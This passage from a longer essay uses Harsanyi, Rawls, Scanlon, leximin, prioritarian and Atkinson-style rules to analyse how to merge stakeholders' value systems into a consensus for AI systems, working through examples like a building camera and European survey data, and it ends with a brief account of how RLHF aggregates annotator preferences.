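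Other parts of their case depend on scale. They argue that no system could compute the best outcome for all of humanity's preferences, that developers have no incentive to build an impartial one, and that such a system would concentrate too much power. These are good reasons not to put a single AI system in charge of the world, but they are weak objections to a merged value system for one building. They propose instead to negotiate separate norms for each role AI systems play, on terms every stakeholder could reasonably accept.

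Even a committed follower of Harsanyi could accept their other point that the rule built into a system is different from the standard for judging its results. People directly exposed to a harm often know more about it than others do, so giving their answers extra weight might produce more total welfare than counting everyone equally. A utilitarian could therefore have good reason to avoid the "utilitarian" setting.

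### Which preferences count

In his 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi bases utility on the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, so the sum leaves out preferences that rest on false beliefs. If a patient asks for an ineffective drug because they believe it is the best one, Harsanyi counts their preference for the drug that works. For the residents, this would mean correcting false beliefs about burglary before merging their value systems.

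He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. In his view utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards one person can't require helping them to hurt another. In a note to the 1992 paper he went further and excluded all "external preferences" (preferences about other people's lives instead of one's own) from social utility.

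Neither exclusion depends on distance, so neither gives a reason to discard a value system merely because it is extreme. The fifth resident, who doesn't want to be filmed, has an extreme grade but a legitimate interest, so the grade stays in. A resident who shares the majority's grade of 0.2 but wants the camera in order to spy on a neighbour has an antisocial preference. Applying the exclusions would require knowing people's motives, which the grades don't reveal, as with the saboteur and the wheelchair user. In the egalitarian case, whoever judges those motives could decide whether the camera records, since dismissing the fifth resident as malicious would switch it on.

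Excluding external preferences would have an even larger effect on the European data. For most respondents, the question of whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples is about other people's families, so Harsanyi's rule would exclude both their approval and their disapproval. It would count only how the norm affects the couples and children themselves, which the survey answers don't show. Both the permission at p = 1 and the ban at p = 2 would lose nearly all their support. Because value systems consist largely of judgements about how anyone should act, a researcher who applied the rule strictly would have very little left to merge.

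## Rawls's case for the worst-off

Rawls also asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, but his answer differed from Harsanyi's. He argued that they would first secure equal liberties for everyone, then arrange economic inequalities to benefit the worst-off. Neither step concerns distances between value systems, so his theory gives little support to the "Rawlsian" consensus. There are better arguments for limiting the largest distance, but they are harder to defend when the person furthest away is an extremist.

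### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), Rawls imagines people who must agree on principles for their society before they know their own place in it. He calls this the original position. Everyone knows general facts about economics and psychology, but a "veil of ignorance" hides each person's class, talents, religion and aims in life, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage.

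Harsanyi's impartial observer assumes an equal chance of being anyone, but Rawls's parties know too little about their society to estimate their chances. Rawls thinks they should distrust probabilities based on ignorance alone, especially in a decision that will bind their descendants. As Neuman points out in *Justice After Identity* (2026), uncertainty about one's identity doesn't by itself give priority to the worst-off. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018), Moehler argues that whether to allow probabilities is a moral question, not a technical one. On this reading, Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances reflects an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's approach reflects autonomy and reciprocity.

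The parties want "primary goods", which are useful for almost any plan of life. These include liberties, opportunities, income, wealth, powers of office and the social conditions for self-respect. Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and association. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged".

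That last requirement, the difference principle, applies to society's basic institutions, and only once equal liberties and fair opportunity are secure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the least advantaged are the group with the smallest share of income, wealth and powers of office, such as unskilled workers on a minimum income.

Suppose one economic system gives everyone 20 units of income. A second gives each person in the poorer half of the population 30 and each person in the richer half 60, and a third gives them 25 and 90 respectively. The difference principle selects the second. Its inequality is acceptable because the poorest are better off than under either alternative, even though the third system has a higher total.

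### When to plan for the worst

Rawls argues for his principles using the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. His example gives the gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars, for three decisions under three circumstances. The last column, added here, shows the average gain if all three circumstances were equally likely.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Average |
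|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | 8 | 12 | 4.3 |
| B | −8 | 7 | 14 | 4.3 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 |

Maximin selects C, whose worst outcome is a gain of 5. But C also has the highest average, so Harsanyi would choose it too, and the example gives no reason to prefer maximin.

Another of Rawls's examples does separate the two approaches. One option pays either nothing or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, maximin gives up a chance of 1,000 to guarantee a thousandth of a unit. Rawls agrees that at some point this becomes irrational. He thinks maximin is plausible only in unusual situations, which have three features:

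1. The people choosing have no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
2. They care little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thinks the original position meets all three conditions for using the maximin rule. People behind the veil of ignorance don't know how likely they are to end up in any given position. His two principles guarantee them equal liberties and a satisfactory standard of living, so they have little reason to gamble for more. Utilitarianism might allow serious restrictions on some people's liberty if others gained enough. He thinks anyone who would gamble with their freedom of conscience doesn't take their own convictions seriously.

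According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later gave the missing probabilities only a minor role and accepted that maximin reasoning alone can't justify the difference principle. A society could guarantee basic liberties, fair opportunities and a minimum income, and then maximise average utility. Its worst positions would be tolerable, so there would no longer be a case for extreme caution. Rawls argued against this alternative mainly by appealing to reciprocity, the idea that the better-off shouldn't gain at the expense of people who already have less. He had already written in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things".

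Rawls also conceded that utilitarianism could come close to the difference principle in economic matters if the parties were very averse to risk. Similarly, a very cautious impartial observer would choose a consensus near the midrange.

### Harsanyi's counterexamples

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) first attacks maximin as a rule for individuals. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying out at once. The worst result of flying is death in a crash, so maximin rules out the better job however small the risk. This example doesn't damage Rawls's argument, because he also rejects maximin as a general rule. It is more of a problem for anyone who sets p to infinity without checking whether the situation calls for such caution.

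Harsanyi's moral examples are harder to dismiss. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle requires the doctor to give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the other patient would benefit far more.

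In another example, society can either teach higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person or train someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might then learn to tie their shoelaces. Giving priority to the worst-off favours the training. Harsanyi adds that it would favour a hugely expensive treatment that slightly improved the disabled person's condition, no matter how many others lost their chance of higher education.

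Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for basic institutions and not for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi found this reply inept. He argued that a country faces the same choice as the doctor when it allocates medical staff among hundreds of thousands of patients, and he asked what number of people could mark the boundary between one morality and another.

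Harsanyi is right that numbers alone can't make the difference. Rawls's better reply is that his principle covers only certain goods and certain people. The principle compares the economic prospects of those who take part in social cooperation, and Rawls left the needs of people permanently unable to work to separate principles, so Harsanyi's examples about health and disability mostly fall outside it. But this defence makes the difference principle much narrower than a general rule of helping whoever is worst off.

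Rawls himself raises a related objection. It seems strange that the justice of giving the rich another billion dollars should depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He answers that such cases won't arise in a society with equal liberties and fair opportunities, where wider access to education tends to reduce inequality. Utilitarians defend themselves similarly when they say slavery would not in fact maximise happiness. Rawls accepts that both theories depend on general facts about society.

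When merging value systems, the trade-off is less lopsided for each individual. On a single pair of values, moving the consensus 0.1 closer to the furthest stakeholder moves it at most 0.1 further from anyone else, but it can move away from many people at once. In the town with 4,000 residents at 0.2 and one at 0.9, the egalitarian consensus is 0.35 closer to the one resident than the utilitarian consensus is, and 0.35 further from the other 4,000.

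Harsanyi accepted maximin as an approximation in problems such as setting income tax, partly because it requires less detailed comparisons of people's utilities. The egalitarian consensus has a similar advantage. If everyone's losses follow the same curve, an organiser doesn't need to know the curve's shape.

### The three conditions in practice

Maximin reasoning supports an egalitarian consensus in some circumstances. Suppose a housing association plans to install AI-run heating in its future buildings and must choose p before it knows who will live there. Each building will have a single temperature, based on the merged grades its tenants give for how much they value warmth over saving energy. Tenants can live comfortably with any consensus within 0.5 of their own grade. If the consensus is further away, some will have dangerously cold flats and others bills they can't pay.

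All three conditions hold here. The association can't estimate how future tenants will differ, a tenant gains little from a consensus closer than 0.5, and a larger distance is intolerable. The egalitarian consensus is never more than 0.5 from anyone, because it lies halfway between the lowest and highest grades on a scale from 0 to 1. The utilitarian consensus could be 1 away from a tenant who disagreed with everyone else. Even with p = 10, a tenant at 1 would be about 0.66 away from the consensus if 400 others were at 0.

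The case depends on every detail. If the association surveyed the tenants first, it would know how many were likely to be left out. If tenants cared about every 0.1, the association would also have to weigh their smaller gains and losses. And if each flat had its own thermostat, tenants could ignore a distant consensus, so it would no longer be intolerable.

Maximin suits the building with the entrance camera poorly. The organiser has the residents' grades and knows that one in five puts privacy first. The four who favour safety care about more than the guaranteed minimum, since they want a camera that the egalitarian consensus switches off. Most people could tolerate a camera in the lobby. It might be intolerable for someone whose abusive former partner could get the footage, but that person needs strict control over who sees it, whatever grade they gave for privacy.

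Even a guaranteed halfway point may be worth very little on matters of conscience. Suppose a hospital merges its patients' views on whether doctors may give blood transfusions to adults who refuse them. If some patients are at 0 and others at 1, the egalitarian consensus is 0.5, which gives no assurance to a patient with a religious objection. A right to refuse would protect that patient completely and still let everyone else accept a transfusion, so cautious people behind the veil would choose it over the compromise.

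### From the worst-off to the furthest away

Rawls's own answer to religious and moral disagreement relies on rights of this kind. He thought reasonable people in a free society would continue to disagree, because the evidence is often hard to assess and people's experiences differ. Equal basic liberties let them live by their own convictions. He hoped their shared institutions would rest on an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles for their own reasons. A believer might support freedom of conscience because faith has to be voluntary, while an atheist might support it because nobody should have to pretend to believe.

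This agreement is very different from a consensus value system, because the believer and the atheist accept the same principle without either moving towards the other's view of religion. Rawls also explicitly rejected surveying the doctrines people hold and designing political principles to strike a balance between them. His objection applies to any merging of people's deepest convictions, for every value of p from 1 to infinity.

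The difference principle can't replace an overlapping consensus because it doesn't measure how far institutions satisfy people's convictions. Abia and colleagues, however, describe Rawls's idea of justice as minimising the largest distance between any individual value system and the merged one. Their example of replacing stairs with ramps also doesn't fit the difference principle well because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls did not intend it to compensate people for disabilities.

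The difference principle allows inequality because, in an economy, higher pay for some people can increase production and so raise the incomes of the poorest. Another mismatch is that a consensus on one pair of values offers no such gain, because moving it closer to the highest grade always moves it further from the lowest.

An organiser who applied Rawls's actual principles would approach the earlier examples differently. With population weights and p = 2 or above, the European consensus supported a ban on same-sex couples raising children. The organiser would first ask whether the ban violated a basic liberty. If it did, which seems likely, no country's distance from the consensus could justify it. In the Dutch consultation, the organiser applying the difference principle would look at how each energy policy affected the long-term prospects of the poorest households, which the merged value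 systems don't show. Neither principle directly settles whether the apartment building's camera should record, because the rules of one building are not among society's basic institutions.

### Better reasons to limit the largest distance

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a more promising argument. He shares Rawls's interest in agreement but drops the veil of ignorance. In an essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he argues that rules for shared life should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Philosophers usually take this to mean comparing complaints one person at a time instead of adding them up, so four mild complaints don't combine into a strong one.

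If residents have stronger complaints the further they are from the consensus, the egalitarian grade of 0.55 minimizes the strongest complaint among the five.

But the strength of a complaint might instead depend on how much the person would gain from the alternative. Moving from the utilitarian grade of 0.2 to 0.55 helps the fifth resident exactly as much as it hurts each of the other four, so each resident's complaint is equally strong. If we may break the tie by counting people, the utilitarian grade wins because four of the five residents prefer it.

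The tie disappears if losses grow faster than distance. With squared losses, moving the consensus to 0.55 would reduce the fifth resident's loss by 0.37 and increase each of the others' by 0.12. The fifth resident therefore has the strongest complaint until the consensus reaches 0.55. Harsanyi's method, which minimizes the sum of these losses, would set the consensus at the mean, 0.34. Scanlon's approach is thus the best argument for the egalitarian setting, provided that distance is a fair measure of what each person has to bear.

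Another reason is stability. Rawls's parties can't renegotiate later, so they have to consider whether they could honour the agreement even if they ended up in the worst position. Rawls calls this problem the strains of commitment. A consensus value system could also fail if the people furthest from it stopped cooperating. Suppose all five residents will accept a consensus only within some maximum distance of their own grade, and will otherwise cover the camera or ignore the rules.

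| Maximum acceptable distance | Residents who accept 0.2 (utilitarian) | Residents who accept 0.55 (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose everyone has the same limit on how much disagreement with the consensus they will accept. If some consensus can satisfy them all, the egalitarian consensus will. If none can, the egalitarian consensus may satisfy nobody, while the utilitarian consensus would have kept the majority in the agreement. An organiser who wants a stable agreement therefore needs to know how much disagreement people will accept before choosing p.

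Rawls also wanted stability "for the right reasons", with people supporting their institutions out of a sense of justice. Moving the consensus towards those who threaten to leave might keep the group together, but it could also reward them for the threat.

Perhaps the most familiar argument for giving priority to the worst-off is that it protects minorities, since at p = 1 a majority can defeat the same minority on every question. But the European data showed that the stakeholders furthest from the consensus are not always the ones that need help.

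### One extremist

Abia and colleagues accept that an extreme grade can pull the egalitarian consensus away from what the majority wants. Such a grade can also remove the protection a larger minority would otherwise have.

Suppose a larger building has 60 residents who grade privacy over safety at 0.3 and 39 who grade it at 0.8. The egalitarian consensus is 0.55, so privacy comes first, as the minority wants. Then a new resident moves in who believes safety should always override privacy, a grade of 0. The egalitarian consensus falls to 0.4, and the camera starts recording. One person has reversed the result for the other 99, while the utilitarian consensus has stayed at 0.3. If a second newcomer has a grade of 1, the egalitarian consensus becomes 0.5, and nobody else's opinion can change it as long as both newcomers stay.

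An extreme view may be sincere and deserve as much respect as any other, as a defender of the egalitarian setting can argue, without entitling two people to decide the outcome for a hundred. Scanlon's approach lets one person's complaint prevail over many weaker ones, but only if that person has reasonable grounds for it. Someone who demands cameras inside their neighbours' flats might be very far from the consensus and still have no reasonable complaint about being overruled. Rawls similarly didn't expect an overlapping consensus to accommodate doctrines that are incompatible with democracy.

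The distance formula has no such limit. An organiser could add one by excluding unreasonable positions before merging, then limiting the largest distance among those that remain. This would follow Scanlon's reasoning more closely, but the organiser would need to decide the grounds for exclusion before seeing anyone's grades. In the larger building with one newcomer, excluding the resident at 0 would also switch off the camera.

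## Leximin, priority to the worse-off and mixed rules

Maximin protects the person furthest from the consensus by making the largest distance as small as possible. It treats all consensuses that achieve this as equally good, even if some leave other people further away for nobody's benefit. A refinement called leximin rules out those needlessly worse consensuses. Other rules give extra weight to the people furthest away without always putting them first.

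### Wasted agreement

Suppose three stakeholders grade two entries on a scale from 0 to 4. Kim's grades are (0,0), Lou's are (4,4) and Mia's are (4,0). Each person's distance from the consensus is the sum of the gaps between their grades and the consensus grades.

| Consensus | Kim's distance | Lou's distance | Mia's distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| (3,1) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
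| (4,0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Kim and Lou are 8 apart, so no consensus can be closer than 4 to both of them. Maximin therefore ranks the three rows equally. Moving from (2,2) to (4,0) leaves Kim and Lou no worse off and gives Mia exactly what she wants, but software that minimises only the largest distance may return (2,2). The utilitarian consensus is also (4,0), so protecting the worst-off here requires no sacrifice from the others.

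One could defend (2,2) because it leaves everyone equally far away, as the "Marxian" principle requires. This defence faces the philosopher Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection, because the equality comes entirely from making Mia worse off and helps nobody.

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the distances under each consensus in order of size. It compares the largest first and, if those are equal, the second largest, then the third, and so on. The largest and second-largest distances are both 4 under all three consensuses, so Mia's distance decides and leximin picks (4,0).

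Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, describe a standard way to compute it, which for distances works as follows:

1. Find the smallest possible value of the largest distance.
2. Without exceeding that value, make the second-largest distance as small as possible.
3. Continue in this way until every distance on the list has its own limit.

With n stakeholders, this takes n rounds of optimisation. Abernethy and colleagues also prove that there is exactly one solution if the possible results form a closed, bounded and convex set. For value systems, leximin therefore determines each stakeholder's distance from the consensus. Two consensuses can still tie, but only if each stakeholder is equally far from both.

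The example depends on adding up each person's gaps. Lera-Leri and colleagues' formula uses single gaps instead, so (2,2) wins outright, because its largest gap is 2 while (4,0) leaves Kim with a gap of 4. Ties then arise only in the entries where people disagree less than they do on the most divisive one. Leximin resolves these ties by placing every entry at its own midrange. In the European data, the egalitarian criterion alone couldn't settle whether to permit divorce, but leximin settles it in favour of permission.

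### Why a huge exponent is not the same as infinity

For Kim, Lou and Mia, every finite p gives (4,0). Kim's and Lou's distances always add up to at least 8, so the pth powers of those distances add up to at least 2 × 4^p. Only (4,0) reaches this minimum with Mia's distance at 0. At p = infinity, Mia's distance no longer counts, and the tie appears.

The same thing happens more generally. The Pólya algorithm reduces the largest error by solving the problem for ever larger p. As *The Polya algorithm on cylindrical sets* (1988) recounts, Jean Descloux showed in 1963 that the solutions approach a single limit if the candidates form a linear subspace, which they do when each entry of the consensus can take any value. Marano, Navas and Quesada call this limit the strict uniform approximation in *Rate of Convergence of the Discrete Polya Algorithm from Convex Sets* (2002). It makes the largest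 gap as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on, so it is leximin applied to gaps. A theorem in Darst's *Convergence of $L_{p}$ approximations as $p\rightarrow \infty$* (1981) implies that the limit for separate entries is each entry's midrange.

The result still holds when linear conditions are added, such as requiring the positions in a ranking to add up to a fixed total. *Rate of convergence of the Pólya algorithm from polyhedral sets* (2005) extends it to every convex set with flat sides. Marano (1990) proved in *Strict approximation on closed convex sets* that the solutions can approach a different limit when the set has curved boundaries.

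A program that solves p = infinity directly may return any of the tied solutions, so it won't necessarily find this limit. This probably explains why Lera-Leri and colleagues' two papers reported different egalitarian judgements of divorce from the same country data.

However, the consensus approaches leximin slowly as p grows. Marano and colleagues work through a case with two opposed groups, in which the distance from the midrange shrinks in proportion to 1/p. For the five residents with the entrance camera, the consensus comes within 0.01 of the midrange at about p = 25. In the town with 4,000 residents against one, this takes about p = 146. Abernethy and colleagues studied a similar method that uses exponentials instead of powers. With that method, the two worst-off positions approach their leximin values quickly, but the others can take arbitrarily long. An organiser who wants leximin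 should therefore compute it round by round. Small numerical errors in the early rounds can ruin the result for some curved sets, but not for flat-sided ones. The sets are flat-sided in the usual case, where distances are sums of gaps and all conditions are linear.

### What leximin requires

The main principle behind leximin is Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose a change affects only two people, bringing the one further from the consensus closer and moving the other further away, without reversing their order. Hammond equity requires society to regard the new outcome as at least as good as the old one, however small the gain and however large the loss.

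D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that leximin is the only rule that satisfies a strict version of this principle and three other conditions. Under those conditions, the rule must favour any change that helps someone and hurts nobody (strong Pareto), ignore people's names (anonymity), and compare two options only by how people fare under them.

In their later survey *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) call Hammond equity controversial because the gain to the worse-off person can be arbitrarily small. Applied repeatedly, the principle can also justify imposing losses on many people to help one. In the town, the utilitarian consensus leaves 4,000 residents at distance 0 and one at 0.7, while the egalitarian consensus leaves everyone at 0.35. We can divide this change into 4,000 steps, each of which moves one neighbour from 0 to 0.35 and reduces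 the dissenter's distance by less than 0.0001. Hammond equity accepts every step, although the neighbour loses 4,000 times what the dissenter gains. Anyone who accepts all the steps must accept the whole change, but finding even one step unreasonable is a good reason to reject leximin.

Leximin is also sensitive to tiny differences. It ranks distances of 4 and 2 above 4 and 3, but it ranks 3.999 and 3 above both, so a rounding error in the largest distance can outweigh a whole unit for someone else. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, shows that no rule can satisfy Hammond equity, strong Pareto and continuity together, so any rule that satisfies the first two must allow such jumps. Maximin is continuous but violates strong Pareto, so it can choose a consensus that is farther than necessary from some value systems.

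### Is there anything between leximin and the sum?

A theorem in Gevers and Deschamps (1978), *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, seems to leave an organiser with only two options, leximin or a utilitarian rule. It assumes that the organiser can compare both people's welfare levels and their gains, and that the ranking does not change if everyone's welfare numbers rise by the same amount or are multiplied by the same positive number. In Sakamoto's summary, the theorem also requires strong Pareto, anonymity, a minimal concern for equity and separability. The equity condition rules out always siding with the best-off. Separability means that people who fare the same under both options do not affect the choice.

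Only leximin and utilitarian rules satisfy all these conditions. The utilitarian rules always favour the higher total, but may break ties in different ways.

The table below shows how the theorem excludes p = 2. One option leaves two people at distances 0 and 6, the other leaves both at 4, and the option with the lower score wins.

| Rule | 0 and 6 | 4 and 4 | After adding 10: 10 and 16 | After adding 10: 14 and 14 |
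|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **6** | 8 | **26** | 28 |
| Largest | 6 | **4** | 16 | **14** |
| Sum of squares | 36 | **32** | **356** | 392 |

Adding 10 to every distance doesn't change what the first two rules choose, but it reverses the third rule's choice. If only differences and levels have meaning, the sum of squares depends on an arbitrary zero point, as does any other finite p above 1.

But a distance of zero means complete agreement, so it isn't an arbitrary point. If the aim is to measure disagreement, there is no reason to require the ranking to stay the same when 10 is added to everyone's distance, so the theorem doesn't exclude the intermediate settings. The theorem is a more serious problem for an organiser who treats distance as a measure of welfare, since people at zero distance are not all equally well off.

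Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, gives conditions that suit a scale with a meaningful zero. He starts with continuous rules that treat people alike and respond to every gain, and adds three requirements. The rule must ignore unaffected people, give the same ranking whatever the unit of measurement, and satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that a transfer of welfare from someone better off to someone worse off never makes things worse if it narrows the gap between them. For positive amounts of welfare, only one family of rules meets these conditions, based on powers and the logarithm. For distances, where less is better, the same reasoning leaves exactly the rules that minimise the sum of d^p, with p ≥ 1. This reasoning supports the formula much better than its philosophical labels do, although it doesn't determine p.

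### Priority to the worse-off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit gave the view its standard formulation in the 1990s, and the legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed it into a method for evaluating government policy. Prioritarians don't value equality for its own sake. They care about how badly off a person is, regardless of whether others are better off, so they see nothing good in moving Mia from 0 to 4.

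Prioritarianism is usually written as a sum of g(u), where u is a person's well-being and g rises ever more slowly, so an extra unit of well-being counts for less when the person already has a lot. If well-being is taken to be −d, minimising the sum of d^p has exactly this form for every finite p above 1. A small reduction in a stakeholder's distance d lowers the sum by about p × d^(p−1) per unit of distance. Compared with the same reduction for a stakeholder at distance 0.4, a reduction for one at 0.8 counts twice as much at p = 2, four times as much at p = 3 and 512 times as much at p = 10.

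Unlike leximin, this rule lets a large enough group outweigh a worse-off stakeholder. At p = 2, one stakeholder at 0.8 outweighs one at 0.4 but not three. At p = 10, more than 512 stakeholders at 0.4 are needed to outweigh the one at 0.8.

The match has two limits. An ordinary utilitarian who thinks losses rise steeply with distance would use the same formula (see the discussion of distance). The match also holds only if the exponent applies to each person's whole distance. Lera-Leri and colleagues apply it to single gaps, which gives priority to large gaps rather than to people who are badly off.

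### Atkinson's inequality aversion

Economists use a similar number to study income. In 1970, Anthony Atkinson proposed judging distributions by a sum of powers of income, with a parameter ε for aversion to inequality. At ε = 0, only the total matters. At ε = 1, an extra pound counts twice as much if it goes to someone with half the income, and at ε = 2, four times as much. As ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin.

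Salas-Molina and colleagues note the resemblance and describe p as a "degree of utilitarian aversion". But ε corresponds more closely to p − 1 than to p, since a small reduction in distance counts 2^(p−1) times as much for someone twice as far away. The two scales also measure opposite things, because Atkinson's formula compares how much people have and the distance formula compares how far they are from complete agreement.

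We can see how much this matters by defining closeness as 1 minus distance and applying Atkinson's formula to it. The table gives the resulting consensus for the five residents. Privacy comes first above 0.5.

| Aversion to inequality (ε, or p − 1) | Powers of distance | Atkinson's formula for closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.502 | 0.460 |
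| Infinity | 0.550 | 0.550 |

At ε = 5, the camera stays off in one column and records in the other. When the consensus is 0.2, the fifth resident has a distance of 0.7 and the others have 0, which looks like extreme inequality. Measured by closeness, the same outcome gives the fifth resident 0.3 and the others 1, which looks much milder. An organiser therefore can't take a value of ε from research on income and expect it to mean the same thing here.

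Setting ε = 1 is equivalent to choosing the option with the largest product of everyone's welfare, a rule named after the mathematician John Nash. Moulin considers it an appealing compromise when people can take turns. In his example, people sharing a room each like one of five radio stations. Maximizing the sum gives all the time to the most popular station, leximin gives each station a fifth, and the Nash rule divides the time in proportion to the number of fans. If the residents could take turns with the camera, it would record for 19.2 hours a day under the Nash rule, 12 under leximin and 24 under the sum.

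### Objections to priority

Prioritarianism faces a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Giving priority according to how people end up can override a preference that everyone shares, as in Mongin and Pivato's example of the two coin tosses. Priority can instead depend on people's prospects, but *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015) points out that this relaxes the standards of rational choice for society. Prioritarians who look at how people end up can reply that everyone prefers the riskier toss only because they don't know who will lose it. The planner knows that someone will end up badly off, and can reasonably give that some weight. This reply is fairly convincing when one person's gain is another's loss, but less so when everyone will have the same outcome.

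The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a related objection about choices that affect only one person. Suppose a resident lives alone and has an even chance of ending up with a grade of 0.2 or 0.9. If the resident is neutral about risk, every setting between the two is equally good, with an expected distance of 0.35. An organiser applying p = 2 would insist on 0.55, although there is nobody else to be fair to. Prioritarians can accept this result or limit priority to conflicts between people. The second option seems better for merging value systems, where p is meant to settle disagreements between stakeholders.

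Critics also complain that the amount of priority is arbitrary. The general view gives no reason to prefer p = 2 to p = 3. But choosing p = 1 also assumes something, that a step closer is equally valuable for everyone, and the alternatives are easy to put to people as a trade. For example, how much farther from the consensus may a stakeholder at distance 0.3 move to bring another at distance 0.6 closer by 0.01? For small moves, the answer is 0.01 at p = 1, 0.02 at p = 2 and 0.04 at p = 3.

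The right answer probably depends on what is at stake. Moulin discusses where to place a facility along a street, which is mathematically the same as choosing a consensus for one pair of values. He finds the median more appealing for a swimming pool, because people who live far away have chosen to do so, and the midpoint more appealing for a post office or police station, because everyone needs access. The choice is harder for a fire station, where both equal access and preventing the most damage matter. By this reasoning, an organiser should use a higher p when distance from the consensus means an unmet need than when it reflects a difference in taste. As with the wheelchair user and the saboteur, the organiser can't tell which it is from the grades alone.

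### Mixing the sum and the maximum

An organiser can also minimise a weighted mixture of the sum of the distances and the largest distance, instead of raising distances to a power. Salas-Molina and colleagues tried this with the seven people who compared criteria for the forest plan in Lycksele. They first gave the two parts equal weight, then divided each by the smallest value it could reach on its own (184.17 for the sum and 4 for the maximum).

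| Rule | Largest residual | Average residual |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 6.00 | 1.05 |
| p = 2 | 4.57 | 1.20 |
| p = infinity | 4.00 | 3.03 |
| Sum and maximum, unscaled | 6.00 | 1.05 |
| Sum and maximum, rescaled | 4.00 | 1.13 |

Without rescaling, the mixture gives the same result as p = 1. Reducing the largest residual from 6 to 4 would subtract only 2 points, but the small increase in the average would add about 14 points to the sum. After rescaling, the same reduction subtracts 0.5 and adds only about 0.08, so the mixture's result includes the reduction.

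The rescaled mixture has the same largest residual as p = infinity but a far lower average, so the consensus that the software returned for p = infinity was only one of many tied solutions, and a poor one. Reducing the largest residual to 4 required raising the average residual by only 0.08, or about 8%, from its value at p = 1. The average almost tripled between p = 1 and p = infinity, and 96% of that increase came from leaving the ties unresolved. Salas-Molina and colleagues credit the mixture's improvement to balancing the two principles and don't mention ties.

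This also changes which setting looks best for the forest plan. The mixture's residuals have a lower average and a lower maximum than those for p = 2, although they vary more. But ties don't explain every serious drawback of the egalitarian setting. In the Dutch consultation, 0.5 was the only egalitarian solution for every link between a value and an option, so neither leximin nor a small weight on the sum would have made that result more useful.

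Mixtures don't always produce a compromise. For the five residents, each 0.1 increase in the consensus between 0.2 and 0.55 adds 0.3 to the sum and takes 0.1 off the maximum. After rescaling, the consensus is 0.2 if the sum has more than 40% of the weight and 0.55 if it has less. At exactly 40%, every point from 0.2 to 0.55 ties, so no weight selects a single point in between. In the town with 4,000 residents against one, the consensus switches when the sum has only 0.05% of the weight. Equal weights therefore give the utilitarian consensus in both places.

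This kind of mixture is an example of what Sakamoto calls rank-dependent utilitarian rules, which sort people from worst-off to best-off and give more weight to the worse-off. Unlike rules that use powers of distance, they rank the options the same way if everyone's distance rises by 10, so they offer a compromise between utilitarian and egalitarian rules even when zero has no special meaning. But they aren't separable, which means that people whom the choice doesn't affect can change the result. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, starting with the person furthest away, and an organiser must choose between leaving Dana and Eli at distances of 2 and 15 or leaving both at 10. If a third person is at 0 either way, the unequal option scores 49 and the equal one 50, so the unequal option wins because lower scores are better. If the third person is at 20 either way, the scores are 92 and 90, and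 the equal option wins. The organiser would therefore have to decide exactly who counts as a stakeholder.

An organiser can keep the egalitarian limit and use the sum only to break ties, but this may give a different answer from leximin. Suppose the five residents also compare privacy with convenience, where the same four say 0.4 and the fifth says 0.7. The dispute over safety already fixes the largest gap at 0.35, so any grade from 0.35 to 0.75 is allowed for this comparison. Leximin sets it at 0.55, which puts privacy first, while minimising the sum sets it at 0.4, which puts convenience first. Leximin is more consistent for someone who thinks the worst-off should always have priority. The sum is the better tie-break for someone who only wants to ensure that nobody is left too far away and otherwise prefers to follow the majority.

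## The same choice in training language models

Developers of language models also have to merge the judgements of people who disagree. They rarely state a criterion for doing so, but the standard training method implicitly applies one that resembles a vote count more than a sum of welfare. Since 2024, researchers have tried to replace it with rules that protect the people the model serves worst.

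### The vote count inside preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. Developers pool these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The predicted share of annotators who prefer answer A to answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), so a wider gap in scores means a larger predicted majority. Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

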